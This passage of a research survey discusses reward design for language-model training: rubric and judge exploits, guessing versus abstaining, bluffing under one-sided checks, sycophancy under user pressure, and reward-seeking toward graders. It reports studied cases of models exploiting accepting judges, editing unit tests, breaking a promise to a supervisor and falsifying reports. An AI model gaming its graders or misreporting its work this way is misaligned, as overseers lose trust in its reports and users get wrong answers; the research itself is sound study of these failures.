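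Policies began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following data, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, length would be an easy bias to exploit, because longer answers often meet more criteria.

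Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first flaw a policy would exploit. Their judges compared mathematics answers with a reference but sometimes accepted empty replies such as a lone bracket or "Thought process:". For each such reply, the researchers multiplied how often the untrained policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{rate of production} \times \text{rate of false acceptance}$$

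Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the reply with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's false-acceptance rate picked the right reply in just six of those runs. In one later test, a reply that the judge accepted 61 percent of the time beat one that it accepted 90 percent of the time, because the policy wrote the first far more often.

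The researchers had to plant these replies in the policy's earlier training data. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote one in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs without planting showed no exploitation. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty reply was often the only success in its group, so GRPO gave it a large value.

The same reasoning suggests that rubric errors are a greater risk than strange strings. A policy seldom writes a lone bracket, but it often covers half of a compound criterion or mentions a related topic. If a marker accepts such answers, training often rewards them from the first step. Lyu and colleagues did not test rubrics, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation.

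### Giving code the first turn

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce the judge's role in marking answers to questions about images by using code for the criteria it can check. If a criterion has a definite target, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. The language model never sees the target, so it can't copy it. A language model marks the remaining criteria without seeing the image, which makes it harder for the model to work out the answer itself and credit the policy for it.

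Code could check 61 percent of the criteria in the marker's test data. The rubric also separates essential criteria from additional ones, and failing any essential criterion reduces the reward to zero. If the fever rubric required as essential that a reply make no false medical claims, the longer reply would receive zero reward.

Across three training sets, this method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 percent on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 percent for ordinary RLVR. Without the code checks, the marker credited 21.2 percent of deliberately deceptive answers, up from 18.0 percent with them.

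Deceptive answers still earned credit on 21.4 percent of the criteria checked by code and 13.7 percent of those marked by judges. The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that judges are more reliable. Code checks can fail because the program compares only the value that a model extracts from the answer, and a deceptive answer can cause the model to extract the wrong value.

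### Whether a rubric is a correctness check

A rubric can reasonably be considered a correctness check. Whether the fever reply warns against aspirin doesn't depend on how much anyone likes the reply, and medical evidence supports the warning. A developer can also fix a faulty criterion, just as they can fix a faulty test suite.

There is also a good case for calling it a written preference, because someone chose the five criteria and decided to award 3 points for a third warning sign and deduct only 2 for a false claim. If the penalty were more than 3 points, the short reply would win, and no evidence could settle the right number. Some criteria have no factual basis. For example, OpenAI's rule that a refusal should include a short apology describes how the company wanted its model to behave.

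A rubric can contain correctness checks, but its total score is a preference. A factual criterion is a correctness check if evidence supports it and the marker applies it accurately. The total depends on which criteria the rubric's author included and how much each one counts. A policy can therefore earn a higher total while making more false claims, even if every mark is correct.

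## Whether rewarding correct answers makes a model honest

Even a check that marked every answer accurately would measure correctness, not honesty. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, but a model is honest if it reports what its own information supports, including its doubts. A model that confidently states a lucky guess is therefore not being honest, even though its answer is correct, and a model that makes a mistake can still be honest if it hedged its answer carefully.

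### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a user asks how many moons Saturn has, and the policy has a 20 percent chance of getting the number right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average reward however unsure the policy is.

A penalty $c$ for wrong answers changes this. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining only if

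$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

When the penalty $c$ is 1, guessing increases expected reward only if the policy is more than 50 percent sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent.

The table shows what GRPO does with a group of eight answers: one correct guess, five wrong guesses and two of "I don't know". Training makes answers with positive values more likely.

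| Answer | Value with no penalty | Value with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2.65 | 2.12 |
| Wrong guess | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, training discourages an admission of ignorance exactly as much as a false answer.

Training does little to encourage guessing on questions where guesses almost never succeed. If the policy picks a stranger's birthday at random, eight guesses will all be wrong 98 percent of the time, and in those cases guessing earns no more reward than abstaining. If each guess has a 20 percent chance of being right, at least one of eight will be right 83 percent of the time. A policy that learns to guess on these easier questions could still start guessing birthdays too.

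In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" partly explains false statements by a model's first training, on ordinary text. The paper proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

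Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but on tests that give no credit for uncertainty, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its doubts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests of this kind. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how such tests are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh them.

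The argument also applies to RLVR, whose usual reward has the same form, and it fits the evidence that RLVR can make models abstain less often. Preference scores wouldn't necessarily make a model more honest, since raters may also prefer a confident answer. But Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions.

### What a penalty for wrong answers costs

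The penalty for wrong answers has to suit the model's ability. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70 percent of the problems it answered. At that average accuracy, answering earns more than abstaining when the penalty is below about 2.3 points.

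In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3 percent of new problems. In the one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering at least 60 percent, although that penalty was slightly above the predicted limit.

A policy that could estimate its chance of solving each problem would have kept answering those it was more than 90 percent sure of, even with the larger penalty. This one stopped answering almost all of them, presumably including many it could solve. The penalty replaced one kind of dishonesty with another, false claims of ignorance, and eliminated nearly all the model's correct answers.

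Asking for a stated confidence avoids the choice between guessing and silence. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $q$ be the confidence that the policy states. A reward can subtract the squared difference between them, known as the Brier score:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward peaks at $p^2$, when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The 20 percent guess about Saturn earns 0.04 on average if the policy states 20 percent confidence, but −0.6 if it claims certainty. The policy therefore earns the most by giving its best answer and reporting how likely that answer is to be right. This requires the verifier to have a reliable reference answer, because an outdated one would train the policy to be confident in wrong answers.

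### Bluffing where a check works in only one direction

Some checks can confirm one verdict but not its opposite. For example, a failed test can show that a program has a bug, but passing tests doesn't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov studied rewards with this asymmetry. Their policy reads a Python function and calls it either correct or buggy. Calling it correct earns $b$ without any check. If the policy calls it buggy, it must also supply an input on which the function should fail, and it earns $r$ if the function does fail there.

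On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability $p$. The attempt therefore earns more on average only if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

If a plain pass-or-fail reward gives 1 point for either verdict, bluffing with an unchecked "correct" earns more on average whenever some counterexamples fail. One of the code models found a working counterexample in 73.5 percent of its attempts, so a working counterexample would have to earn at least 1.36 times as much as an unchecked "correct" to remove that advantage.

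Most of the experiments used logic puzzles in which the policy had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. The researchers deliberately rewarded the policy for claiming, without a valid proof, that a conclusion followed. They measured honesty as the share of impossible puzzles that the policy called impossible. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honesty of 20 percent or less.

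Honesty can recover in a run whose ratio starts slightly below 1, because the policy gets better at the honest task during training. In four runs on the easier puzzles with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6 and 48 percent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. The success rate of honest attempts had risen from 77 to about 86 percent, which raised the ratio above 1.

To test whether this improvement mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with one that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better attempts earned nothing extra. All four runs with random rewards collapsed, so the average reward at the start of training is not enough to predict whether a model will end up honest.

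Increasing the reward for honest attempts also works only up to a point. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that two code models still called correct after 100 training steps.

| Model | Before training | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80 | 79 | 45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74 | 78 | 52 |

At a ratio of 3, the models labelled most buggy programs correctly but also labelled about half of the correct ones as buggy. Training on one kind of program had changed how they labelled the other. Early in training, the same effect works in reverse, and learning to approve correct programs makes a policy approve buggy ones too. Runs with ratios only a little above 1 therefore moved towards bluffing before they recovered.

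The researchers also checked whether the collapsed models had lost the ability to solve the puzzles. Before training, they fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal activity to tell possible puzzles from impossible ones. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still scored a possible puzzle above an impossible one 92 to 99 percent of the time, although the scores of impossible puzzles had shifted towards "possible". The models still represented the right answer but had stopped giving it, so "bluffing" is a fair description.

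These were small models, and the rewards were designed to encourage the behaviour, but the asymmetry is common. A factuality reward that gives credit for any claim the retrieved evidence doesn't contradict has it too, and such rewards can also favour vague answers.

### Testing a correctness reward under pressure from users

Sycophancy, unlike guessing and bluffing, requires a user with an opinion. Most mathematics and coding prompts contain no such opinion, so training on those prompts can't directly reward a policy for contradicting a mistaken user, however accurate the verifier is. Any effect on sycophancy would have to carry over from training on other behaviour.

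In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used GRPO with several rewards to train a model on true-or-false questions that included pressure from the user's stated view. Their main reward, which used no reference answers, cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23 to 4 percent and raised accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 percent. Training on known correct answers worked equally well.

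That second result directly supports using a correctness reward. When training prompts contain users' mistakes and a verifier grades the answers, the policy can learn to resist those mistakes.

The main reward comes from the Bayesian truth serum, a method that Prelec proposed in 2004 for getting honest answers from people when nobody can check them. It pays for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Here the respondents are the answers in one GRPO group. Each gives a verdict and predicts what share of the group will say "true". The reward for response $i$, which gives answer $a$, is

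$$r_i = \log\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{x}\,\|\,y_i)$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the share of the group that gave answer $a$, and $\bar{y}_a$ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. The second term lowers the reward when the response's prediction, $y_i$, differs from the actual split, $\bar{x}$.

Suppose a user insists that Jupiter has the most moons, and the model must say whether this is true. Five of eight responses answer "false" and three answer "true", but all eight predicted an even split. Each "false" scores $\log(0.625/0.5)$, or 0.22, and each "true" scores $\log(0.375/0.5)$, or −0.29. All eight receive the same small penalty for their predictions, so training favours "false".

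Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in large groups, a sycophantic response scores lower on average than an honest one. The proof assumes that each response behaves like a person with a private belief who tries to maximise the score. Removing the term that scores predictions eliminated the improvement, but a related method that asks for no predictions also worked. Two variants of the truth serum did not work. The team suspects that the improvement comes from rewarding rarer answers more, but it compared only four methods on one dataset.

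The truth serum rewards the model for reporting its own belief, which may be false. If most responses sincerely favoured Jupiter and the group had predicted an even split, "true" would earn a higher reward. A reference answer would correct that mistake. The two rewards may have performed alike here because the model could usually produce the correct answer and only needed to learn not to abandon it. The truth serum used considerably more computation than methods that train on labelled answers, so it is most useful where labels are scarce.

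True-or-false questions measure only part of sycophancy. They can't show whether a model would still praise a weak essay or encourage a reckless plan, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did.

These experiments also didn't include a preference model, so they don't test a combined reward. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues measured sycophancy, so their results can't confirm the earlier calculation in which a fact check cut agreement from 30 to 5 percent. A convincing test would train on prompts containing users' mistakes and measure agreement both before and after that training, because Yao and colleagues found that models can start giving in to users at earlier stages of training.

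### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

A model trained on verifiable rewards might learn to adapt its answers to what it expects the grader to reward, instead of to the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that considers rigging a program to pass its tests but decides against it because it expects graders to notice. That model is reward-seeking but hasn't hacked anything. A well-known game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, although it had no concept of a reward.

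Behaviour alone usually can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task well act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a model uses style $f$, the measure is

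$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where the logit is the log-odds of a rate. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Opposing the two preferences matters because a helpful model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. The team used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such instructions as a test.

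They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that contained no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the grader's preference conflicted with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leadership wanted or European law. In pairs that did not include the grader, the gap between the two sides changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

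Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did with the first belief, so that belief did not make it dishonest. The second belief made it keep its promise. A similar pattern appeared when the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The late checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward.

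Training on exploitable tests had an even larger effect in one model. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models with unit tests as the reward, and both learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, with no matching run that used a preference model, so it can't show that verifiable rewards produce more reward-seeking than preference scores do. The method may also be biased, because it showed a slight lean towards the grader on three of four tests when Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users. Such a bias would matter less when comparing checkpoints, which all received the same documents.

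### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, in which the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is a useful test because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so comparing them isolates that stage.

One person ran the replication during a training course, and a negative result with this method is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the measurements became reliable. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Olmo 3's training may also have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect.

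*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that Olmo 3 mentioned it might be under evaluation more often after supervised fine-tuning, much less often after DPO, and more often again after RLVR. This doesn't contradict the replication, because noticing a test is different from choosing whatever the grader wants. The two studies of reward-seeking suggest that it can grow during reinforcement learning but is not an inevitable result of verifiable rewards.

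### Where the comparison with sycophancy fails

Reward-seeking and sycophancy both make a model's answer depend on someone's approval instead of the evidence. Both are hard to detect when the evaluator is right. A model that correctly answers "Saturn" may be honest, or it may only be matching the user's belief or the grader's reference answer.

But seeking reward can also conflict with sycophancy. If a user suggests Jupiter and the model expects a grader to compare its answer with "Saturn", it has to correct the user to get the reward. An accurate verifier can therefore make a reward-seeking model less sycophantic wherever the model expects a check. The risk of sycophancy is greatest where the model expects no check or expects the grader to make the same mistake as the user.

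Sycophancy and reward-seeking may also have different causes. A user often states the mistaken belief in the prompt, so a model can agree by repeating it, and base models shift towards suggested answers even before any reward training. Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, requires the model to represent a grader and work out what it will reward. They suggest that the same model could try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders in coding tasks. A developer who found little sycophancy in chat would still need to test for reward-seeking elsewhere.

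### Rewarding honesty directly

Developers can also reward truthfulness directly. OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at truthfulness, openness about its reasoning and other desirable traits, and reported improvements on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the approach with open models and data. In GPT-OSS-20B, 100 training steps improved these traits in subjects outside the training data and made the model more robust to prompts that assigned it a harmful persona.

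Improvement on unfamiliar subjects suggests that the model learned more than a set of approved answers. But a reward-seeking model could also do well on such tests if it recognised what they measured. Højmark and colleagues warn that this kind of training may teach a model what graders reward without changing its goals. Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results with other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.
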